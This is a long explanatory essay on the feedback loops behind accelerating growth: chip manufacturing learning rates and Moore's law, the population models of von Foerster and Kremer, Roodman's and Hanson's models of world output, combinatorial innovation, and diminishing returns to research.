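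The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had already been running close to capacity. Managers there were more likely to switch from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, send work to subcontractors and try to reduce absenteeism. So demand caused improvement, but apparently less through repetition than by forcing managers without spare capacity to find better methods. It is therefore risky to assume that making more chips automatically lowers their cost.

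For chips, the measured learning rate depends heavily on which production experience is counted. In a 2026 revision, Goldberg and colleagues estimated the rate from 17,089 survey responses on the prices that chip designers paid manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. Their model allows for changes in demand, competition, wages and chip quality. If a manufacturer learns only from making the same kind of chip, the learning rate is 4.5%. It rises to 12.4% if the manufacturer also learns from its other chips, and to about 22% if it also learns from manufacturers abroad.

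The evidence for learning from abroad comes from latecomers. Chinese manufacturers entered the market with lower prices than the pioneers in Taiwan and Japan, then cut them more slowly, as if they had started with some of the pioneers' experience. Early subsidies could also explain this pattern, but latecomers in several other countries show it too. The estimates also depend on the data and model. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of the original version, put the learning rate at 4.7% when manufacturers learned from all their own chips, while the revision put it at 12.4%.

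Goldberg and colleagues count better manufacturing equipment as part of learning from abroad. If much of the 22% comes from better equipment, the feedback loop involves the whole industry and its suppliers, and a single chipmaker gains much less from doubling its own output.

### The roadmap

Chipmakers needed their suppliers to deliver better products on time. A finer manufacturing process requires new lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto silicon, along with new masks, coatings and measuring instruments. Different companies make these, and one late item can hold up the rest.

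From the early 1990s, American chip companies published a joint roadmap, which an international one replaced later in the decade. The roadmap listed the line widths and tolerances manufacturers would need in each future year and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. An equipment maker could start on a machine years before the first order, with some confidence that other suppliers were working to the same date. This is one reason writers such as Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

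A shared target makes the growth record harder to interpret. If companies spend more when they fall behind schedule and less when they are ahead, transistor density grows at the planned rate whether the feedback is strong or weak. The steady doubling of transistor counts may reflect the schedule, and the growing number of researchers who worked to meet it, more than a feedback exponent of exactly 1. The last edition of the international roadmap was published in 2016.

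### When parts of the process stopped

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard of IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, about twice as many transistors fit in the same area. If they also lower the voltage in proportion, each transistor uses half the power and switches about 40% faster, so the chip speeds up without running hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, failed around 2005, when lower voltages began to let too much current leak through transistors that were switched off.

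According to Zhang, each generation of processors used to raise clock speed by 40%, while the extra transistors increased the work done per clock cycle by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of two. Together these gains doubled performance. Without the gain in clock speed, doubling the speed of a single core takes two generations. Zhang also estimates that transistor density now takes more than three years to double, so doubling a core's speed would take more than six. Manufacturers responded by putting several cores on each chip, but that helps only with work that software can divide among them.

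Transistor counts kept rising after 2005, so Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended. But buyers gained less from each new generation of chips, which weakened the link between better chips and more spending in the market loop.

Meanwhile, factories became more expensive. A new one costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). To recover that over five years, a plant must earn $4 billion a year on top of wages, materials and other running costs. If the cost of a factory grows faster than the industry's revenue, the industry can afford fewer new factories in each generation, even if total sales rise.

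Growth in density has slowed further. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production with its N2 process in late 2025. According to TSMC, a typical chip is about 15% denser on N2 than on N3E, which it had introduced two years earlier. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double.

AI chips have improved faster, largely by means other than shrinking transistors. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its B200, which shipped in volume in 2025, has 208 billion and is about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia made the B200 with a version of the same manufacturing process and joined two large pieces of silicon, so most of the gain came from using twice as much silicon. For Rubin, the 2026 successor, Nvidia announced 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many, but five times the speed when running AI models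 in four-bit arithmetic. Calculating with fewer bits has brought large gains, but like reclaiming wasted space on chips, as Moore's engineers did before 1975, it can only go so far. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to four and have few left to remove.

### AI in chip design

In 1965 Moore imagined software that would turn a logic diagram into a working circuit "without any special engineering". Engineers have long used conventional design software for much of this work, and they now use AI tools for some of the rest.

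The best-known case is also the most disputed. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system that learns to arrange the large blocks of a chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months, and Google used it for its own AI chips. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt the method. Their *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) found that commercial software and an optimisation technique from the 1980s generally produced better layouts. Google's researchers replied that the team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. The objection is reasonable, but the size of the system's advantage remains uncertain.

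In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code and automated tests select the best. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Google's ordinary design software also found them at a later step, so the direct gain was small.

Both examples concern single steps in design. A better layout can get more speed out of the same transistors, but smaller transistors depend on the manufacturing process. To strengthen the part of the loop that has slowed most, AI would also have to improve chipmaking machines, materials and factories.

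## Growing populations and growing knowledge

The chip industry's feedback loops draw on inputs from outside, such as a growing number of engineers and customers. Over thousands of years, though, population growth is itself part of a feedback loop. Better farming feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and some of those ideas improve farming. This loop is the oldest explanation of accelerating growth that researchers have tested with numbers.

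### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Animals usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for food. Von Foerster's team reasoned that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

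N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. Written as dN/dt = kN^p, the fit has p = 2.01, so the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and notes that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

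The formula was fairly accurate for more than thirty years. It gives 4.0 billion people for 1980 and 5.0 billion for 1990, a little below the actual figures of about 4.5 and 5.3 billion. In 1987 *Science* published the follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", one of several that Umpleby lists on his website. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the date. Population later fell far behind the formula, which gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The world had a little over 8 billion on 13 November that year.

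Von Foerster did not mean the forecast literally. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek argument that people should limit population growth before scarcity did it for them. Von Foerster's paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would bring families down to little more than two children. It gives no economic explanation of why more people should mean faster growth.

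### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the missing economics. He starts with a farming economy on a fixed amount of land:

Y = AL^α

Y is total output, A is the level of technology and L is the population. The exponent α is less than 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is AL^(α−1), which falls as the population rises.

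Kremer then assumes, as Thomas Malthus did in 1798, that population follows the food supply. When income is above subsistence, population grows, which pushes income back down. If the subsistence income is ȳ, the population settles at

L = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Here 1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer puts it at about a third at most. If it is one third, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

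The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, however many other people there are, and everyone can use the idea at no extra cost. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = gL

where g is research productivity per person. Since L is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

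(dL/dt)/L = gL/(1−α)

Multiplying both sides by L makes dL/dt proportional to L². This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster's team had found.

Most of the loop's strength comes from the growing population. If we measure technology instead of people, p is 4. Existing technology contributes 1, because each idea improves it by a fixed percentage. The loop through population contributes 3, because 1% better technology supports 3% more people, who have 3% more ideas. If each idea instead adds only a fixed amount to technology, however advanced it already is, the direct contribution drops to zero and p falls to 3. Kremer shows that the growth rate of population still rises in this case, in proportion to L^(2/3). Population growth therefore accelerates even under much more pessimistic assumptions about research, such as those of the economist Charles Jones.

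### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the prediction against estimates of world population going back to 1 million BC, mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The table groups his data into longer periods.

| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Average growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | about 1 | below 0.00073 | over 90,000 |
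| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 | 0.037 | about 1,900 |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 | 0.073 | about 950 |
| 1600–1800 | 545 | 0.25 | about 280 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59 | about 120 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 | 0.87 | about 80 |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.0 | about 34 |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 1.8 | about 38 |

Across 37 periods of unequal length, each additional billion people was associated with a population growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. If technology had advanced at a fixed pace, the growth rate would have been unrelated to population size. When Kremer estimated the power of L from the data instead of assuming it was 1, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

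The model fits the data less closely than these results suggest. For population to rise hyperbolically from 4 million to 170 million in the 10,000 years before AD 1, each billion people would have to add 2.4 percentage points to the growth rate. To match the data from AD 1 to 1600, each billion would have to add only 0.25 points. This number is constant in the model, but it apparently fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. The drop hardly shows in Kremer's regression, because growth in both periods was tiny compared with growth in the twentieth century. He found some sign of a break around 200 BC, and suggests that the settlement of new land may have raised growth before then. The estimates are better evidence that growth accelerated over the long run than that it followed a stable law.

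### Regions cut off by the sea

Modern countries make a poor test of the loop because inventions spread. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, and it did not need a large population of its own to invent it. A proper test needs regions that exchanged nothing. Several regions became isolated around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. If they started with similar technology and population density, the largest would have had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

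| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools, so a very small population may lose knowledge as well as produce less of it. The last inhabitants of nearby Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, there would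 be only a 1 in 24 chance that the four regions in the table would rank in order of size by technology.

This comparison supports the claim that more people produce more ideas better than the world totals do, because geography set the initial differences in population. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. For instance, over half of Australia is inhospitable desert.

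The sizes of the gaps also fit the model poorly. The model matches the Old World's population density only if each billion people adds 3.35 percentage points to the growth rate, more than six times Kremer's estimate from world population data. Even then, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure.

### How richer families broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to whatever number technology can support, but real families cannot multiply that quickly. In his fuller version, technology improves faster and faster as the population grows, until births can no longer keep up and income per person rises. At low incomes, extra income makes the population grow faster. Above a certain level, it slows population growth, because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, and because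 families invest more in education. The loop therefore ends once it has raised incomes enough to slow population growth. This slowdown is part of what demographers call the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. At a population of 8 billion, Kremer's historical relationship would imply growth of about 4.2% a year, four times the actual rate. Von Foerster's team had discussed laws and taxes to limit family size but, as Cohen told Gibbs, did not account for people choosing to have fewer children.

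Once better technology no longer leads to more people, the feedback exponent p for technology falls sharply. In Kremer's simple model, it falls from 4 to 1, so a constant population produces exponential growth in technology. If each idea adds only a fixed amount, p falls from 3 to 0 and technology grows linearly.

Kremer's fuller model explains the slowdown in population growth without invoking famine or war. However, he built it after growth had been falling for two decades, so the slowdown is not an independent test of his explanation.

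### Roodman's model of world output

Population is no longer a good measure of how much a society can invent. David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead used gross world product, the total value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019 and starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series largely follows the population estimates.

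Roodman illustrates the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Suppose reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output even with the old technology, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment can now be four times as large, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises to 6 and output to 36. In this example, labour grows with output, as it did before the demographic transition. Today something else would have to play that role, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another acceleration.

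In the version he fitted to history, the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so p is about 1.55 and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. He added random shocks to this equation, so that a plague or an early invention affects all later output. In 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC in one and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. The median date of the explosion was AD 1527. In a larger set of 10,000 simulations, the real record mostly stayed close to the middle.

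Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. That range reflects only imprecision in estimating the median, not the further spread of dates that random events would cause or the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt the equation. For a series of dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the nineteenth century seems to have broken with the earlier pattern. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations.

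World output has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% a year to about 3.5%, according to a comment on *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. With p at 1.55, three doublings should have tripled the growth rate.

Roodman thinks the slowdown could be a pause, since earlier ones ended in bursts of innovation. Like other modellers, he does not take the infinity literally. In another simulation, he let the growing economy use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run economy is unstable and has a wide range of possible futures, which is a much weaker claim than predicting an explosion in 2047.

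### How reliable the ancient estimates are

All of these models rely on population estimates for periods without censuses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. In *20 Century* (1998), the economic historian Brad De Long found that most long-run population estimates were close together, except one for 5000 BC that was about eight times the others. He warned that this agreement did not show that the estimates were correct.

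Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. When he fitted population data up to 1700, he estimated the power of L at between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. A power of 0 means exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model requires a power of 1. Garfinkel also thinks the model exaggerates the role of invention before modern times. Farmers increased output largely by clearing land, spreading existing crops and acquiring more draft animals. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas was a one-off cause of some of the growth after 1500.

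Christiano agreed, in a reply to Garfinkel, that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy. He gave an example that shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The real increase was far smaller, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase. That is not far from the fortyfold increase in Kremer's data, so most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 disappears.

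Christiano still finds continuous acceleration more likely, because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and because a single smooth process needs fewer assumptions than several separate ones. Garfinkel answers that a one-off transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth over that period.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman argues that it hardly matters whether the power is exactly 1, because any value above 0 puts p above 1 and so leads to a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, and Garfinkel's range includes such values. Taken at face value, the data up to 1700 count against Kremer's simple model but cannot distinguish slower hyperbolic growth from ordinary exponential growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating pattern in his arguments about the future, calls the historical data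 a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

### Growth in separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models history as a series of eras, each with its own constant doubling time, rather than as a steady acceleration. He fits these eras to estimates of world output since 2 million BC. His preferred version gives the following results.

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
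|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry is so late because Hanson's equation allows old and new ways of producing to complement each other, which makes the transition gradual. Farming took over quickly because it competed with hunting for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition was slower, and world output still doubled only about every 15 years when Hanson was writing.

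In this account, by contrast, p is 1 within an era, and a larger population does not raise the growth rate. Hanson suggests that faster growth becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. More people could help the economy reach that point sooner without raising the growth rate beforehand.

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. A closer fit was to be expected, because his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. Growth since then has not followed Hanson's curve either. At the crossover in 2020, his equation implies growth of about 5.5% a year, which would double output in under 13 years. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

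Growth could accelerate again even if history is a series of separate eras. Growth in each of Hanson's eras was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before, and if the next era did the same, output would double every one to two weeks. Roodman notes that a series of such jumps, each sooner than the last, would also lead to a singularity. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues more cautiously that because growth has sped up greatly in the past, even someone who trusts no particular explanation for this should give some probability to its happening again.

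The earlier eras are little help in estimating when the industrial era will end. Hanson asked when it would end if it lasted for as many doublings of output as an earlier era. His preferred calculation gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. A simpler calculation, which adds the eras together, gives 1963, 2032 or 2066.

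## New technologies made by combining old ones

Kremer attributed accelerating growth to a growing population, while another account attributes it to the growing number of technologies. Most inventions combine earlier ones. Gutenberg's printing press brought together movable type, paper, ink and a wine press, and the first aeroplanes joined a glider to an internal combustion engine. Each new invention can then become part of later ones. If this feedback loop is the main cause of acceleration, progress could keep accelerating even after the population stops growing.

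### Counting the pairs

A stock of M technologies contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Ten technologies form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If inventors turn a fixed share of the pairs into new technologies each year, dM/dt is roughly proportional to M², which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) derive this equation by assuming that any two inventions are equally likely to combine.

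Suppose there are 100 technologies, and 0.1% of the 4,950 possible pairs produce something new each year. That gives about five inventions in the first year, or 5% growth. With 200 technologies the growth rate is 10%, and with 400 it is 20%. The first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five, and the number of technologies becomes infinite in year 20.

Much depends on the assumption that a fixed share of all pairs succeeds each year, including pairs inventors have already tried. Suppose instead that each pair gets one trial and 0.1% of trials succeed. The original 100 technologies then yield about five inventions. Those five form some 500 new pairs, which yield half an invention on average, and progress soon stops. With a stock of 2,000, each invention would form 2,000 new pairs and lead to two more inventions on average, so growth would take off. Whether growth stops or takes off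 therefore depends on the size of the stock and the share of combinations that work.

### Circuits built from earlier circuits

Most combinations of working parts do nothing useful. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) tested whether random combination could still produce complicated technologies. The program started with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step, it randomly wired together up to 12 existing circuits and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. It kept the new circuit as a component for later steps if it came closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts.

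Some runs found a circuit for adding four-bit numbers within 250,000 steps, while others took more than 675,000. With a shorter list of goals, all useful for addition, the program built an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs as an eight-bit adder, so a random search without intermediate goals would have had practically no chance of finding it.

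Success depended on those intermediate goals. A full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, is a natural part of larger adders. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the list, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. Discoveries came slowly at first and then in clusters, because a few circuits were useful in many others while most led to nothing further. The experiment is good evidence that reusing parts makes complicated inventions feasible, but much weaker evidence about growth curves, since the list of goals was finite and written by the experimenters.

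### The adjacent possible

Inventors can also combine more than two things at a time. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. He and his co-authors turned the idea into an equation for the number of different goods in an economy, which Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, write in this form:

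M_{t+1} = M_t + P[α₁C(M_t, 1) + α₂C(M_t, 2) + α₃C(M_t, 3) + …]

Here C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods from the current stock, M_t. Pα_i is the chance that such a choice leads to a valuable new good, and it falls as i rises. The first term covers improvements to a single good.

*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) shows how fast the number of goods can grow through combination. If every combination of two or more goods succeeds, a stock of two becomes 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. If few combinations succeed, the number stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. When one combination in 10,000 succeeds at each step, a stock of two goods takes about 7,800 steps to explode, but a stock of ten takes only 20. Each extra good at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can replace a part in any existing one, so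 the wait for the next good at least halves each time.

*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) presents a model in which inventions arrive at random. In one example, the number of goods starts at 10 and becomes infinite after 242 units of time on average. By the paper's formula, growing from 10 to 100 goods takes 195 units, while growing from 1,000 goods to infinity takes less than a hundredth of a unit.

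Koppl and colleagues allowed combinations of at most four goods, which brings p close to 4 once the stock is large. They added equations for capital and output and fitted the model to world output from AD 1 to 2015. They argue that the Industrial Revolution had no special cause, that people who tinker and trade were bound to set it off eventually, and that it began in eighteenth-century England largely by accident.

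The fit is weak support for this. The model has nine adjustable numbers, including a starting stock of 50 or 88 goods that Koppl and colleagues chose to match the curve, and it takes population from the historical record instead of explaining it. The equation also cannot produce a slowdown, but growth in world output has slowed since the 1960s. Koppl and colleagues decline to forecast a singularity and cite von Foerster's forecast as a reason for caution.

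Such a model may be nearly impossible to test before growth explodes. In one variant by Cortês and colleagues, single goods give rise to new ones at a rate of 1% a step, while combinations succeed only once in a million tries. The stock of goods grows exponentially for about 200 steps and then explodes, and the earlier curve gives essentially no warning. A long record of exponential growth therefore neither rules out nor supports a loop of this kind.

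### Too many combinations to test

Someone has to find out which combinations work. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better varieties. He also gave the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials before finding one that worked as a light bulb filament (retold in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*). Weitzman concluded that potential ideas are abundant, and that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn them into usable ones.

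Suppose laboratories can test 1,000 pairs of technologies a year. With 100 technologies, they can test all 4,950 pairs in about five years. With 1,000 technologies, there are 499,500 pairs, which would take about 500 years to test, so adding more pairs no longer speeds up invention. If 1% of tests succeed, the laboratories produce ten inventions a year however large the stock is, so p has dropped from 2 to 0. If testing capacity grows in proportion to the stock, p is 1 and growth is exponential. For p to exceed 1, a 1% larger stock would have to raise testing capacity by more than 1%, perhaps by both increasing research budgets and making each test cheaper.

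Better technology makes some tests cheaper. According to Teng's *Innovation through Recombination* (2025), drug companies use automated screening to assess up to millions of molecules. Researchers may also learn to choose better candidates to test. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changes in how specialists write about technologies are an early sign of innovation. Neither finding shows that testing capacity grows faster than the stock of technologies.

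### When very good combinations are rare

Testing more combinations helps only if there are good ones to find. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked, at an early seminar on the arithmetic of combinations, whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Charles Jones recounts this in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) and models the problem. In the model, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, because each recipe either includes or omits each ingredient. Each recipe's quality is random, and producers use only the best one found so far.

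Suppose one recipe in 10 has a quality of at least 1, one in 100 has at least 2, one in 1,000 has at least 3, and so on. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, the best of which has a quality of around 3. Twenty ingredients make about a million, with a best of around 6, and forty make about a trillion, with a best of around 12. The number of recipes grows exponentially, but good ones are so rare that the best quality rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients.

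The result depends on how quickly very good recipes become rarer as quality rises. The table shows what happens if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year.

| Distribution of quality, from more to fewer very good recipes | Long-run growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|
| Pareto or lognormal | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential (as in the example) | 2% a year |
| Normal | 1% a year |
| Gompertz | Equal absolute gains, so the growth rate falls |

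In Jones's model, researchers add ingredients at a rate proportional to R^λN^φ, where R is the number of researchers, N is the number of ingredients, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and φ is the feedback exponent for ingredients. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so the number of ingredients can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers does too. The model therefore shows that combination need not produce acceleration, but the assumption about φ rules out one way it could.

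Weitzman's problem also applies here, since nobody can test a trillion recipes. Jones answers that experts dismiss most bad recipes at once, much as chess grandmasters quickly pick out good moves from a huge number of possibilities.

Jones's evidence on how rare good ideas are is indirect. In an older model by Samuel Kortum, very good ideas are less rare, and each improvement raises productivity by a certain percentage on average, so a constant number of improvements a year is enough for exponential growth. In Jones's model improvements are small, so their yearly number must itself grow exponentially. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones thinks the record as a whole favours his model, though he accepts that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents. A separate count of breakthrough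 patents is mixed evidence for either model, since it rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

### Technologies that fall out of use

The stock of usable parts can also shrink as technologies become obsolete. Cortês and colleagues found that losing a fixed share of goods at each step hardly matters, because the stock either dies out or soon outgrows its losses. Solé and colleagues got a different result by assuming that an invention becomes harder to combine as newer ones accumulate. In the simplest case, only the latest 1,000 inventions can be combined. They always form 499,500 pairs, however many inventions came before, so growth becomes linear.

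Obsolescence can also be more gradual. If an invention's chance of being part of a new one is proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of newer inventions, then p = 2(1 − γ) for pairs. A γ of 0.25 gives p = 1.5, and there is no singularity if γ is 0.5 or more. Jones cites research showing that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still go into new patents, which suggests that few become completely useless. But γ depends on how often inventors use the old technologies, which the 80% figure does not measure.

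### Evidence from patents and drugs

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) looked for combinations in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, including one for measuring and testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. When examiners add a code, they also reclassify the older patents it applies to, so the labels are comparable across two centuries.

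About 77% of the patents have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% at the end of the period. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes grew exponentially together. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, but the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing. Throughout the record, about 60% of new patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used.

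Inventors are unlikely to run out of combinations soon. The existing codes form about 13 billion pairs, before counting larger sets, and Youn and colleagues found that inventors had used only a small part of the possible combinations. The gap between possible and actual combinations also widened over time. This is evidence against the simple hyperbolic loop, in which inventions grow as fast as the number of possible combinations, and it fits Weitzman's view that something else determines the rate of invention. The steady 60% is less informative, because a share of patents can stay constant however fast the number of patents grows.

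*The Innovation Paradox* (2023), a newer study, tests for acceleration more directly. If new technological concepts become building blocks for others, the total number of concepts should grow at least exponentially. The study found that the number grew only linearly, and that new concepts became less original over time. Because the count weights trivial and major concepts equally, it could miss acceleration in the value of inventions.

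In drugs, building blocks can be defined more precisely as functional groups, the chemical units that determine many of a molecule's properties. Researchers can then check whether a new drug introduces a new group or only rearranges known ones. Teng found that, among patented anti-allergic drugs, 79% of new drugs between 1990 and 2010 were new combinations of known groups and 13% introduced a new group. New groups became rarer over time, but the drugs that introduced them drew a stronger stock market response and more citations from later patents.

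Teng then fitted a model of competing firms to these data. In the model, growth continues with recombination, but without it growth drops by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero, because firms find it harder and harder to discover groups that nobody has used before. The estimate comes from one class of drugs with relatively simple molecules, so recombination's contribution could be quite different in other industries.

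## Why ideas become harder to find

The drug companies in Teng's model run short of new chemical groups because chemists have already found the easiest ones. The same may be true of technology in general. Economists say research has diminishing returns when each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last. In that case, the growth rate can fall even while better tools keep helping researchers. The argument from diminishing returns, which began with a puzzle about the number of researchers, is the most developed one against endless acceleration.

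In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, much as Kremer later made it proportional to the number of people. Doubling the number of researchers should then double the growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones argued that the records of industrial countries contradict this prediction, and he changed one exponent in Romer's equation to fit them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) points out that the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 200 years despite a large increase in research spending.

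### Jones's equation

With one further exponent for crowding among researchers, the equation is

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort (for now, the number of researchers) and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many advances. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.41 times as many, because some of them pursue the same discovery or repeat one another's work.

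The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and it combines two opposite effects. Past discoveries provide better instruments and more knowledge to build on, but they also use up the ideas that were easiest to find. They may also slow new discoveries by giving inventors more to learn first. Fort and colleagues cite a 2009 finding by the economist Benjamin Jones that as knowledge grows, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams.

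Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δL^λA^(−β). Romer's model is the case where β is 0 and λ is 1. When β is above 0, the growth rate falls as technology improves, unless research effort rises enough to compensate. With constant effort, the feedback exponent p is 1 − β, so the loop stays positive as long as β is below 1.

Now suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. L^λ then grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g, A^β grows at βg. The growth rate stays constant only when the two keep pace, so λn = βg, which gives

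g = λn/β

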